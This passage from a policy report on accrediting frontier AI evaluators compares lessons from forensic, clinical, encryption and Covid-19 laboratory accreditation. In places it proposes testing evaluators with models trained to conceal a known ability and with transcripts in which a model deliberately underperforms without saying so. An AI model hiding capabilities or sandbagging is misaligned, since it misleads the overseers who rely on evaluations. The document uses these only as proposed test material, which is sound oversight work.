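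However, a documented change procedure does not ensure that staff understand the changes. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and forensic science has an example of how this happens. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a firearms examiner at an accredited laboratory that had revised its quality manual. The examiner wrongly believed that the new manual no longer allowed inconclusive results, and reported a definite conclusion on a test instead of the inconclusive one originally planned.

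Assessors can guard against this by picking one recent change and watching the staff responsible for it run the old and new methods on a current model. Assessors can also ask for the history of the evaluator's code, which shows when staff wrote each part and is harder to invent afterwards than a report.

Even honest records may not predict how an evaluator will handle the next change. An evaluator that coped with three new models by writing harder questions each time might still fail when a model needs further training to show what it can do. A record of solving different kinds of problems is better evidence, such as replacing a saturated task set, finding a safeguard that rerouted queries, and rebuilding a broken scaffold.

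It is not known whether even a varied record predicts much, and the evidence from medical laboratories is not reassuring. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, found no study that clearly showed that proficiency testing reduces errors in routine work. Although testing had been mandatory for some laboratories for four decades, they described the idea that test results predict routine performance as "largely untested". Accreditation bodies for AI could compare each evaluator's results from year to year, and stop relying on past results if they turned out to predict nothing.

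### A surprise exercise

The closest existing model for a surprise exercise comes from animal medicine. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the US Food and Drug Administration ran for 14 veterinary laboratories. Each laboratory received an account of calves dying on a farm, an image of damaged brain tissue, and frozen liver and brain samples. The laboratories had to choose their own tests, whereas in an ordinary proficiency test the organisers would have told them which chemical to measure.

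The laboratories had 14 days to report on the image and name three likely causes, and 21 days to submit chemical results and a diagnosis. The organisers asked for the likely causes before the chemical results so that laboratories could not adjust the list to fit them. Thirteen of the 14 laboratories correctly diagnosed lead poisoning.

The exercise shows that an organiser can test a whole investigation in three weeks. It is weaker evidence that the laboratories could handle something new, because lead poisoning is common in animals. The laboratories had also volunteered, and the organisers offered two question sessions beforehand.

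An accreditation body could run a similar exercise with a model trained to conceal a known ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw. In the first week, the evaluator would submit a plan listing the dangers it intended to test for and how it would test for them. It would submit its findings in the third week.

Some of the models should have no hidden ability. Otherwise, evaluators who knew that every exercise contained a danger could pass by reporting one each time. People also often find what they expect to find. Scurich and Albright examine a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. None of the four matched, but some examiners assumed that one had to. For the three bullets that were not from an obviously different type of gun, 19.2% of the answers were false matches.

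The exercise would take two or three weeks of a team's time, and building a convincing model would require skilled staff. Several evaluators could share the cost if they took the exercise at the same time, before the answer spread. But because they would know they were being tested, the result would show their best work, which might be better than what their customers usually get.

### Blind tests and announced tests

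Laboratories have often given special treatment to samples they knew were tests. Peterson and colleagues recount that after testing became mandatory for some American medical laboratories in the 1960s, some laboratories reportedly analysed test samples several times and submitted the average. Others gave every test sample to their best analyst, or compared answers with another laboratory first. Rules under a 1988 law banned these practices and required laboratories to handle test samples like patients' samples. Even honest laboratories can find this difficult, since test samples usually come in different containers and often need a special flag in the computer system.

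In a blind test, the laboratory receives the sample as if it were ordinary work. Two early American studies compared blind and announced tests, and both found more errors when laboratories did not know they were being tested. The first, from 1977, found more false positives and more missed substances. The second, *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988), covered 50 commercial laboratories, which received samples both openly and blind. On the open samples, the laboratories did about as well as in existing programmes, where the Los Angeles Times (1986) had reported accuracy of 90% to 95%. They apparently missed more drugs on the blind samples. Davis and colleagues had significant difficulty running the blind tests and comparing the two sets of results, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

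The best modern evidence comes from the Houston Forensic Science Center, an accredited laboratory that serves the city's police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory's quality staff invented cases, with false names and real police case numbers, and submitted them through the police property room. By 2018 they aimed to make about 5% of each section's casework blind tests. Between September 2015 and December 2018, analysts completed 901 test cases, all satisfactorily.

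Analysts spotted 51 of the tests, or about 6%, leaving out 40 cases in which examiners knew they were doing a blind check. The giveaways included handwriting too neat for a police officer and fingerprints that were "too good". The centre gave a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who identified a test correctly and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. It then used the analysts' reasons to make the tests harder to spot.

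The perfect record is less impressive because examiners could avoid errors by calling a comparison inconclusive. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) analysed 558 determinations from 51 blind firearms cases at the centre. Examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, but they called 225 comparisons (40.3%) inconclusive even though each had a definite right answer. Some of the bullets were in poor condition, so many of those answers may have been reasonable. But an AI evaluator could similarly pass without finding anything if an accreditation body accepted "we could not rule out the ability" every time.

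Announced tests can be too easy as well. Scurich and Albright note that firearms examiners usually get 1% or less of the questions wrong in the main commercial tests, and that the provider's president acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. An accreditation body for AI should therefore not let evaluators choose and pay their own test provider.

The Houston programme was affordable. Supplies cost about $30,000 in 2018, compared with $28,000 for announced tests from outside providers. Hundl and colleagues think a programme also needs at least two full-time staff.

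Blind tests of whole frontier evaluations would be much harder to arrange. A developer would have to submit a specially prepared model as if it were a normal release, and the evaluator's staff would probably know which models to expect. An evaluator that completed 20 evaluations a year would get one blind test at Houston's rate, so it would need ten years to collect ten results.

Testing parts of an evaluation is more practical. An evaluator may have to grade hundreds of transcripts for one model. A quality manager outside the testing team could add transcripts with known answers, including some in which the model deliberately underperforms without saying so. If these made up 5% of a set of 400 transcripts, the set would include 20 blind tests. The tests would reveal careless grading and missed warning signs, but not whether staff could build a better scaffold. An announced exercise can test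 that skill.

### Repeating a finished evaluation

In a re-performance, a second team repeats a finished evaluation with the same access to the model. Disagreement between the teams is useful because a success in a dangerous-capability test is stronger evidence than a failure. If one team gets a model to complete an attack and the other does not, the transcript is usually enough to tell which team was right about the model.

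The second team should not see the first team's conclusions. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's answer. In Houston, examiners initially reached different conclusions in eight of 40 blind checks, then resolved the differences by discussion. Nobody knew the correct answers in the European cases, so that study shows how much knowing a colleague's answer affects examiners, but not whether blind checking makes them more accurate.

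Agreement between evaluators does not prove that they are right. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and two evaluators each have a 90% chance of finding it. If their results are independent, they agree 82% of the time, and both miss the ability in about 1% of those agreements. If each has a 60% chance, they agree 52% of the time, and both miss it in about 31% of those agreements. Evaluators who use the same scaffold or learned the same techniques would both miss it more often.

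When agreement becomes the standard, a test can accept answers other than the right one, as the 2023 firearms test did. All four bullets came from a different gun, but the provider also accepted "inconclusive", partly because it was the most common answer. An accreditation body should therefore use re-performance to find abilities an evaluator missed, and models with known abilities to judge accuracy.

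Repeating the whole evaluation could cost as much as the original. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks of audit quality, which could include such repeats. It would be cheaper to repeat one part, chosen after the first team has finished so that the team can't give that part extra care. The developer would also have to keep the old model available until the second team finishes.

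### How many challenges an accreditation body would need

One test says little about an evaluator, because good evaluators sometimes fail and poor ones sometimes get lucky. Suppose a strong evaluator passes 90% of novel challenges and a weak one passes 60%. If an evaluator passes each challenge with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing at least *k* out of *n* is the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of

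C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* challenges from *n*.

| Passes required | Strong evaluator succeeds | Weak evaluator succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 22% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 34% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 17% |
| 12 of 15 | 94% | 9% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 5% |

Three challenges are too few, because requiring a perfect score on them rejects more than a quarter of strong evaluators and still accepts more than a fifth of weak ones. Ten work fairly well, and 15 is the smallest number that can keep both error rates below 10%.

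American medical laboratories already meet that number. For most regulated substances, they receive at least three rounds of five samples a year and must get four out of five right. But a blood sample is much quicker to analyse than a frontier model. If each challenge took an evaluator's team a week, 15 would take more than a quarter of the year. An accreditation body could spread the challenges over two years, but by the end many of the scaffolds and elicitation techniques tested would be out of date.

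An accreditation body could save time by stopping once the answer was clear. With these pass rates, each pass multiplies the odds that the evaluator is strong by 1.5, and each failure divides them by four. A body that began with even odds could stop when they reached nine to one in either direction, for example after six straight passes or two straight failures. On average, this rule needs about nine challenges for a strong evaluator and seven for a weak one, and it keeps both kinds of error below 10%.

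Retakes make any pass rule easier to meet. A weak evaluator has a 17% chance of passing eight of ten challenges in one attempt, but a 42% chance of doing so at least once in three. The accreditation body would need to count earlier failures or limit how often an evaluator could try again.

The challenges must also differ from one another. If staff find the right way to prompt one model, they may pass every task that uses it. With an average correlation of 0.2 between results, ten challenges give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. Developers release enough frontier models in a year for each of the ten challenges to use a different one, but the accreditation body would not know any model's true abilities. It would probably have to make many of the challenges itself or get them from governments' AI institutes, which already run joint tests.

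The pass rates of 90% and 60% are assumptions. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* provides some evidence on how much specialist laboratories vary. It examined results from laboratories that used their own procedures to test for inherited disorders. Clinical sensitivity, roughly the share of disorders they identified, ranged from 82.4% to 91.0% across four kinds of test. Sensitivity was lower when the signs were subtle or complex, and a minority of laboratories made most of the errors.

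A weak evaluator might therefore be better than the table assumes. If it passed 75% of challenges on average, it would meet the eight-out-of-ten rule 53% of the time. With 10 or 15 challenges a year, an accreditation body could reliably exclude very poor evaluators, but it could not reliably tell good ones from average ones.

### Assessors who know less than the evaluators

An accreditation body may have trouble finding assessors who understand frontier testing as well as the people they assess. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that public bodies may struggle to control quality if they know too little about how an outside organisation developed its tests. Elicitation is particularly hard to judge from a report because staff may have to develop it separately for each model. Few people can develop good biosecurity evaluations, so the best-qualified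 assessors may work for a competitor or for the evaluator itself.

Models with known abilities reduce this problem. An assessor can check whether the evaluator's staff found a flaw-finding ability that somebody trained into the model, without being a better hacker than they are. The people who make the challenge do need that skill, and they can make mistakes. In Houston, quality staff once contaminated a cocaine test sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, but the answer key listed only cocaine. Evaluators should therefore be able to contest a failed challenge and have the model re-examined.

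Accreditation bodies could also test skills that many evaluations share. Peterson and colleagues proposed this for genetics, where there were too many tests to have a separate proficiency test for each. They recommended testing common steps, such as reading a DNA sequence. For AI, separate challenges could cover elicitation, scaffold building and grading. One team of specialists could then test evaluators that work on cyberattacks, biology or loss of human control, and call in subject experts only where a challenge required subject knowledge. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that software for checking whether evaluations work could help governments decide which organisations to accredit.

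### Dependence on a few staff

A small evaluator's ability to adapt may depend on one or two people. ILAC's 2010 guideline encourages some concentration by calling for management to authorise an experienced person in each technical field to take overall responsibility for new methods. If that person left, the evaluator's records would still look good and its past exercise results would still be true, but it might no longer be able to repeat them.

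Spare staff make an evaluator much less likely to lose a skill. If each person who can train models for elicitation has a 25% chance of leaving within a year, an evaluator with one such person has a 25% chance of losing the skill. With two people the chance falls to about 6%, and with three to under 2%. These figures assume that people leave independently, which is optimistic, because an AI company might hire the whole team at once.

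Relying on another organisation carries a similar risk. The one laboratory that failed the veterinary exercise had named suitable causes and chosen the right test. It then had technical problems and sent the lead measurement to a subcontractor, which reported 0.24 micrograms per gram when the true figure was about 16. An evaluator that rents its scaffolds or hires outside biologists could fail in the same way, so an exercise should include the evaluator's usual subcontractors.

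Assessors can test whether an evaluator's ability to adapt depends on particular staff by choosing who takes part in a surprise exercise. They might run one challenge with the evaluator's usual team and another without its head of elicitation. If the second team fails, the accreditation body could require the evaluator to train a replacement.

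## How accreditation has coped with fast change in other fields

Accreditation bodies have dealt with fast-changing work before, with mixed results. In 2020 UKAS accredited its first laboratories for Covid-19 testing about a month after it opened a fast-track route. Police forces in England and Wales have known since 2011 that they would need accreditation for digital forensics, yet only about a third of casework on phones and computers meets the requirement. In the United States, a shortage of experts led NVLAP to stop accepting applications from new laboratories that test encryption products.

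### Encryption testing in the United States

US government agencies can only buy encryption products that meet a federal security standard, now FIPS 140-3. NVLAP accredits private laboratories to test these products. The laboratories send their reports to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian government, and CMVP's reviewers decide whether to certify each product. A shortage of experts can therefore delay both the accreditation of new laboratories and the validation of products already tested.

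*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that products have become more numerous and complex and reach the market faster. It concludes that innovation is outpacing the capacity of vendors, laboratories and validators. Vendors also had to replace products certified under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. After 21 September 2026, agencies could use those products only in existing systems, according to guidance published by HCAI, a Californian health agency.

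The accreditation rules for laboratories include checks on their ordinary work. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-153-2024r1* (2024) counts the number of test reports a laboratory submits as evidence of its continuing proficiency. NIST's *Lab Bulletin LB-149-2023* (2023) assigns laboratories points for errors in their reports and requires them to keep their total below 12. An AI oversight body that read every evaluation report could score evaluators in a similar way.

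These checks need expert readers, and CMVP ran short of them. On 9 March 2026 NVLAP paused applications from new laboratories, including any it had received since 1 January 2025. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) attributes the pause to CMVP's lack of resources to ensure that applicants could be assessed in good time. A laboratory that applied in January 2025 waited 14 months to learn that its application was on hold. NIST gave no date for reopening applications, but laboratories that were already accredited could carry on.

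Product validation had a separate queue, which products joined only after a laboratory had finished testing them. Waiting times under FIPS 140-3 rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 days in May 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, which used data from an Amazon monitoring project. In June 2024 CMVP began issuing interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, attributes their "reduced assurance" to a less rigorous review.

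Testing laboratories disagreed about whether this worked. atsec considered the queue much improved by late 2024, but Lawlor (2025), in slides for another testing laboratory, said that the interim certificates had not significantly shortened the wait. In September 2025 CMVP had 236 products in process and, by Lawlor's estimate, about 15 staff. It had issued a total of seven certificates in August and September. At that pace, certifying all 236 products would have taken more than five years.

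CMVP then planned to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026, partly by reviewing some simpler products more narrowly. Public tracking pages suggest that waits fell. An Amazon product listed in May 2025 waited about 329 days for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. An Intel product listed in June waited 250 days, and a TuxCare product listed in October waited 207. Three products are too few to establish an average, but NIST's *Modules In Process List* also suggests shorter waits. On 30 November 2026, it showed 172 products, of which only 13 were waiting for a reviewer. Nine of those had waited less than five weeks, and the other four, all from SK hynix companies, had waited more than 11 months.

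NIST has also hired a contractor to help review submissions and is developing software to automate parts of the process, so it is hard to tell which change helped most. The queue for products shrank in the same period that NVLAP stopped accepting new laboratories. Reviewing products and accrediting laboratories both require CMVP's experts, and CMVP may have given priority to products. A government office that reviewed every frontier AI evaluation could face the same choice, and it would harm the field if it kept up with established evaluators' reports by turning new evaluators away.

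Encryption testing and AI evaluation both have to keep up with fast software releases and depend on a few specialists. But encryption laboratories, like the health-software laboratories that NVLAP accredits, work from published test procedures, while AI evaluators often design their own. Encryption laboratories can also check many results exactly, because a correct encryption algorithm turns a given input and key into a known output.

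### Digital forensics in England and Wales

Digital forensic units recover evidence such as messages, photographs and video from phones, computers and cameras. These devices, and the apps and encryption on them, keep changing, so a method that recovered every message from a phone last year may miss some after a software update.

UKAS accredited its first digital forensic work between 2000 and 2004. According to UKAS's *Further supplementary written evidence* to Parliament, the Forensic Science Regulator, the official who sets quality standards for forensic science, announced in December 2011 that all digital forensic work would need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation by 2015. The deadline later moved to 2017, and many police forces missed it, as the Regulator complained in the *Annual Report 2017*. In January 2021 the Regulator still described compliance as "increasing slowly", in a report quoted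 in Forensic Focus' *Lessons Learned In Digital Forensics Standardization*. Parliament gave the Regulator legal powers that year, and statutory enforcement began in 2023.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026) estimates how much casework in each field complied with the requirements. The table also includes the figures for three older kinds of forensic work.

| Activity | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
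|---|---|---|---|
| Data from phones, computers and other storage devices | 19% | 37% | 33% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 18% | 19% |
| Recovery of CCTV footage | 22% | 21% | 59% |
| Technical audio work | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Crime scene examination | 43% | Not surveyed | 40% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 75–89% | Not surveyed | Over 90% |
| DNA analysis | Over 90% | Not surveyed | 99.99% |

Part of the improvement since 2023 arose because the 2025 survey counted every activity in each field, while the 2023 survey counted only one. Only 80 of the 136 organisations on the survey system responded in 2025, and some counted devices instead of cases. The audio figure probably fell because units chose a permitted alternative to accreditation that the survey did not capture well.

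Accreditation is behind in digital work, but changing technology is only one possible reason. Many organisations did little until the requirement became law, and the Regulator says accreditation takes several years. Crime scene examination relies much less on new software, yet its compliance rate is only 40%. However, police forces also do most fingerprint comparison. Their deadline for accrediting it was October 2018, a year after the digital one, and over 90% of that work now complies. The same organisations therefore did much better at accreditation where the technique was settled.

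Validation figures are more direct evidence that change is a problem. Among units doing specialist video work in 2025, 76% said they had suitable equipment and 68% said they had competent staff, but only 27% had validated their methods, up from 10% in 2023. Units in a changing field have to repeat validation more often than any other task, so critics of accreditation would expect this gap.

Units usually seek accreditation first for recovering data and later for analysis. No organisation in the survey had accreditation for specialist video analysis. AI evaluators could likewise get accredited for standard question sets first, while their work on elicitation, which needs more judgement, stays unaccredited for years.

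The Forensic Science Regulator's office described its experience with ISO/IEC 17025 in *Quality Standards for Digital Forensics*. The Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2022* (2024) argues for such standards in general, on the grounds that reliable results depend on the whole organisation as well as on individual experts, and that a good quality system makes it easier to introduce changes. It also notes that some forensic scientists in the 1990s resisted these systems as bureaucratic and a restriction on innovation, and that the resistance recurred as new groups adopted them.

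The compliance figures cannot settle that dispute, because they measure how much work meets the requirements, not how many mistakes each unit makes. An unaccredited unit might do excellent work. A better test would be to give accredited and unaccredited units identical phones loaded with known messages and compare what they recover.

The Regulator has since relaxed the rules where accreditation fitted badly. Police can now recover ordinary CCTV footage under a national police framework instead of accreditation, and almost 115,000 staff had completed the framework's basic training by July 2025. In October 2025, the Regulator removed the accreditation requirement for crime scenes because a new code of practice had changed the rules so much that existing accreditations no longer showed compliance. It plans to restore the requirement in April 2027. Accreditations in an AI scheme could become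 outdated in the same way if a government updated its testing requirements faster than accreditation bodies could reassess evaluators against them.

Of the three fields, digital forensics is most like AI evaluation, because staff in both must keep validating methods for new software. Validation is easier in forensics in one respect, since an examiner can put known data on a phone and see what a method misses. Digital forensics is also a much larger field. The 57 organisations that reported work on storage devices in 2025 included 39 police forces, which have many duties besides forensic science. Frontier evaluators are fewer and more specialised, so they could probably gain accreditation faster than the police did.

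### Covid-19 testing in the United Kingdom

In early 2020, laboratories had to introduce tests for a new virus. UK Biocentre, one of the first large British testing centres, began processing samples by hand within four days and later handled more than 30,000 a day, its chief executive told Patel (2020).

British medical laboratories are normally accredited for every test they perform. Most work under ISO 15189, a sister standard to ISO/IEC 17025. The main Covid-19 test used PCR, an established way of copying genetic material until a machine can detect it. Under rules like those in EA's *Description of scopes of accreditation for medical laboratories* (2022), a laboratory with a flexible scope that already covered PCR could therefore have added the Covid-19 test without prior assessment.

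Britain relied on new accreditations and extensions of scope to accredit Covid-19 testing, and these would have taken several months. In May 2020 the health department, the NHS and UKAS agreed that laboratories could not get accreditation in time for the first phase of the pandemic, according to the *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* by UKHSA, the UK's public health agency. Testing went ahead without accreditation, and laboratories were to obtain it as soon as practical.

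UKAS created a fast-track process for accrediting COVID-19 testing at laboratories that already had accreditation for other tests. Labmate Online's *New Fast Track Application Process to Allow Laboratories Covid-19 Accreditation* (2020) reported it on 6 May, and UKAS made the first two awards at the beginning of June. One went to an NHS trust for testing patients and the other to London's Metropolitan Police for testing its own staff. UKAS's *Guidance on application for accreditation to include COVID-19 testing* (2020) explains that UKAS consulted the government about which applications to handle first. By the time Patel's article appeared that autumn, only about a dozen of the more than 70 laboratories that had applied were accredited.

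A much larger group followed when the government made accreditation compulsory for private test providers. More than 500 laboratories applied, most of them new to accreditation, and the government set deadlines of around six months, according to an account of UKAS's work published by BMTA, a trade association for testing laboratories. UKAS assessed laboratories by video, replaced several reports with one, and checked corrections in a meeting instead of exchanging documents. Working remotely, it found roughly the usual number and kinds of problems, although it had not yet compared the results with later site visits. By October 2021 UKAS had accredited 245 public and private organisations to take samples or test them, according to CQI's *The vital role of UKAS accreditation in Covid-19 testing*.

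Meanwhile, the government's own testing service, NHS Test and Trace, used contractors that weren't accredited. It asked them to commit to seeking accreditation and checked their documents against 34 criteria of its own. One contractor, Immensa, began testing samples under a second government contract at its Wolverhampton laboratory on 2 September 2021. Staff had set the wrong threshold for how much virus counted as a positive result. The laboratory processed about 417,000 tests before UKHSA stopped the testing on 12 October, and UKHSA first estimated that about 43,000 of the results were false negatives. A later UKHSA analysis put the number at up to 39,000 and linked the errors to as many as 55,000 extra infections and possibly 23 deaths (BBC News, *Immensa lab errors may have led to 23 Covid-19 deaths*).

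The Royal College of Pathologists (2022) took the case as proof that accredited laboratories are important. The case does show that a one-off review of documents can miss a serious error, but accreditation might have missed it too. Immensa had applied to UKAS for accreditation only for its private work, which by then used a different machine from the one that produced the errors. If UKAS had granted that application before September, Immensa could have called itself accredited even though the accreditation did not cover the faulty tests. UKHSA's investigators also could not conclude that fixing any single weakness in the government's contracting and monitoring would have prevented the error.

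Better use of results might have exposed the problem sooner. Public Health Wales had raised concerns about the share of positive results from the same laboratory under Immensa's first contract. Officials did not consider those concerns when they awarded the second contract, because procurement rules let them take into account only significant past failures. The error came to light after many people tested positive at home and then negative at the laboratory. UKHSA now compares results across laboratories every day to find unexplained differences (UKHSA, 2022). AI evaluators' results could be compared in the same way if several evaluators tested the same model, but a few models a year would provide much weaker statistical evidence than thousands of samples a day.

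Like frontier evaluation, Covid-19 testing was urgent, and customers needed results before accreditors could assess the laboratories. But the technical problem was easier because PCR was familiar, laboratories could obtain samples known to contain the virus, and home tests gave an independent check within days. In frontier evaluation, by contrast, a dangerous ability that an evaluator misses could stay hidden until another evaluator finds it or somebody misuses the model.

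### Which of these conditions AI evaluation has

Four conditions could explain why accreditation moved faster in some cases than in others.

| Condition | Encryption | Digital forensics | Covid-19 | Frontier AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable techniques | Mostly | No | Yes | Only in part |
| Known answers to test against | Many | Can be made | Yes | Few, costly to make |
| Enough assessors or reviewers | No | Unclear | Stretched, but expanded by remote work | Probably not |
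| Legal or emergency powers | Purchasing rules | Enforced only from 2023 | Yes | Mostly voluntary commitments |

Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions properly, but comparisons within each case help. Police forces' success with fingerprints suggests that a stable technique makes accreditation much easier. In the encryption programme, products still waited two years when there were too few reviewers, even though the requirements were stable and the answers were exact.

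Emergency powers let British laboratories start work before accreditation, and a later legal requirement brought in hundreds of applicants. UKAS still had to assess each laboratory, and it handled the extra work mainly by changing its own procedures. Legal pressure had a clearer effect on whether organisations applied, as the slow start in digital forensics shows, than on how quickly they were assessed. Governments could use it to make AI evaluators seek accreditation, but a deadline would achieve little without assessors who understand frontier testing.

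Frontier AI evaluation most lacks known answers to test evaluators against and assessors who understand elicitation. Accreditation bodies would have to create the known answers by training them into models. The shortage of assessors may be easier to manage than in the other fields, because a country might have ten evaluators to accredit instead of 500 laboratories.

The Covid-19 case also suggests that it helps to be accredited already. UKAS could extend an existing accreditation in about a month at best, but it had to take most private providers through the whole process. The first laboratories through the fast track may have been unusually well prepared, but UKAS also had less to assess. AI evaluators could gain the same advantage by seeking accreditation now for experimental design, record-keeping and the testing methods they already use. When a model required a new technique, assessors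 would then have to examine only that technique.

Some frontier tests will still have to start before anyone can accredit them. For similar cases in public health, UKHSA's investigators recommended publishing the stages by which a laboratory will reach full accreditation, agreeing them with UKAS, and stating how long the interim arrangement will last. NHS Test and Trace had set no such end date, and contractors could work for 18 months on the promise of future accreditation. For AI, a regulator could accept a new elicitation technique provisionally for six months, require the evaluator to label its results as unaccredited, and stop accepting the technique if assessors had not approved it by then.

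## Whether recognition abroad arrives in time

Developers usually release a frontier model in many countries at once, so a regulator in one country may want to rely on tests done in another. Suppose UKAS accredits a British evaluator, which then reports that a new model cannot plan a serious cyberattack. A Japanese regulator can rely on that accreditation only after accreditation bodies from other countries have examined UKAS, UKAS has joined an international arrangement, and the Japanese authorities have agreed to accept results that come through it.

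| Step | Who decides | How long it takes | How often it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of the evaluator | National accreditation body | Perhaps six months to two years in a new field | At least every five years |
| Peer evaluation of the accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries | About 13 months, from application to vote | At least every four years |
| Entry to the arrangement | Vote of existing members | 30 days, included above | After each peer evaluation |
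| Legal acceptance | Foreign government or regulator | No set time | When the rules change |

The range in the first row comes from British experience with Covid-19 testing and AI management systems. The 13 months come from the rules of the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), the region's association of accreditation bodies. APAC (2026) asks for applications six months before the visit and allows about a month for the evaluation. The accreditation body then has up to three months to correct any problems, and the report, its review and the vote take about three more months. These are targets that evaluations can overrun. If a first evaluation has no final report two years after the application, the team leader must write an account of what happened.

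Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has run the worldwide arrangement since 1 January 2026, when it replaced ILAC and IAF. Its *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) assures regulators that recognition of existing results continues without interruption, and that rules naming the old arrangements can stay in force until somebody updates them. Global ACI has paused the introduction of its new mark for certificates to complete trademark registrations, according to *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026), a notice from Australia's accreditation body, NATA. Laboratories can use the old marks in the meantime.

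### Why recognition covers a new field at once

Accreditation bodies join the arrangement for an activity and a standard, such as testing under ISO/IEC 17025, and don't join separately for each field, such as food, steel or software. For example, ILAC's list of signatories simply gives testing and calibration under ISO/IEC 17025 for Azerbaijan's accreditation body, both from 28 August 2025.

Under the arrangement's terms (ILAC, 2022), each signatory must recognise the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own within that scope. If Azerbaijan's accreditation body accredited a frontier evaluator tomorrow, UKAS would have to treat that accreditation as equivalent to one of its own, even though it has never accredited such an evaluator.

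The regional rules work the same way. APAC (2025) lists the documents that recognition covers at each level. For testing, it lists ISO/IEC 17025 and leaves the details to each laboratory's scope. The only extra document for a particular kind of testing is the World Anti-Doping Agency's standard for laboratories that test athletes. Certification schemes, by contrast, need their own entries, so the list includes ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and a companion standard for the firms that certify against it.

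ILAC's members must approve the addition of a new type of activity to the arrangement. ILAC's *Latest revisions of P4, P5 and R6 published* reports that the General Assembly had to pass a resolution before the arrangement could cover biobanks, which store biological samples. Frontier evaluators would need no resolution if accreditation bodies treated them as testing laboratories.

ILAC's mutual recognition arrangement binds only accreditation bodies. Under its terms, it creates no legal rights or obligations and "does not provide any recognition or accreditation under any law or regulation". Signatories must encourage regulators and buyers in their own countries to accept foreign reports, but they can't make them do so. Mutual recognition therefore removes the need to retest products in an importing country only where that country's authorities have agreed to accept the results. European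 Accreditation goes too far when it says that mutual recognition removes this need in each importing country.

Governments can agree in advance to accept results from evaluators accredited abroad. Global ACI offers regulators a model clause that accepts results from any organisation accredited by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". A regulator that adopts the clause makes the legal decision once, for every signatory. Within the EU, Regulation 765/2008 similarly requires national authorities to accept accreditations from one another's peer-evaluated accreditation bodies, so an evaluator accredited in Germany could rely on its accreditation in France wherever French rules required one.

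### What peer evaluators actually see

Peer evaluators may never check how an accreditation body assesses AI evaluators, which makes recognition on the first day less reassuring. Under the global rules (IAF/ILAC, 2025), a visit should preferably last one week, and one team member is normally assigned to each accreditation standard. The team watches the accreditation body's assessors at work under each standard, although it can leave some standards until the next evaluation, four years later. Since all testing comes under ISO/IEC 17025, watching an assessment of a food laboratory can also meet the requirement for AI testing.

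Suppose an accreditation body accredits 300 testing laboratories, two of which test frontier models. If the team watched one randomly chosen testing assessment, its chance of seeing AI work would be 1 in 150. Team leaders choose assessments partly by risk, so the real chance could be higher. However, the risk factors listed by IAF and ILAC cover extensions to new activities and standards, not to a new field within testing. Regional associations can add their own factors, and AI testing would be a good one to add.

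Peer evaluators also read a sample of files, and the rules for this step are more useful. The team has to check how the accreditation body chose its assessors and technical experts, and whether their expertise matched the laboratory's scope. In an hour with an AI evaluator's file, the team could see whether anyone who assessed that evaluator understood elicitation.

A foreign regulator could ask an accreditation body for its peer evaluation report. APAC does not publish these reports, but the body may share its own in confidence with interested parties. If the report never mentions AI, the regulator knows that recognition rests on how the body handles other kinds of testing. That is still some evidence about its AI work, because a body that picks unqualified assessors for chemistry would probably do the same for AI.

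Recognition can also lapse for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. APAC can suspend an accreditation body, normally for up to six months. During the suspension, the body may not issue accreditation documents that carry the international mark. A frontier evaluator could therefore lose the benefit of recognition because its accreditation body had neglected its oversight of medical laboratories.

### New accreditation bodies have a longer wait

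An organisation set up only to accredit AI evaluators would start outside the arrangement. To apply for recognition from the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), it would need at least three years of full operation and two accredited organisations in each field of recognition. APAC defines full operation as having taken applicants through a whole cycle, from application to re-accreditation. A body with a five-year cycle might have to wait five years, while one with a 12-month cycle could qualify after three.

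The global rules are looser. IAF and ILAC require an applicant to have experience of running an accreditation body, but it needs to have completed only one accreditation procedure in each scope when it applies. Other regions could therefore admit a new body sooner.

The wait would affect several of the proposals for AI. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is not a national accreditation body, and the oversight board that Brundage and colleagues propose would not be one either. Their approvals would not count under the arrangement unless they joined it. They could avoid the delay by supplying technical experts and test models to a national accreditation body that is already a member and having that body issue the accreditation.

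### The legal step in the European Union

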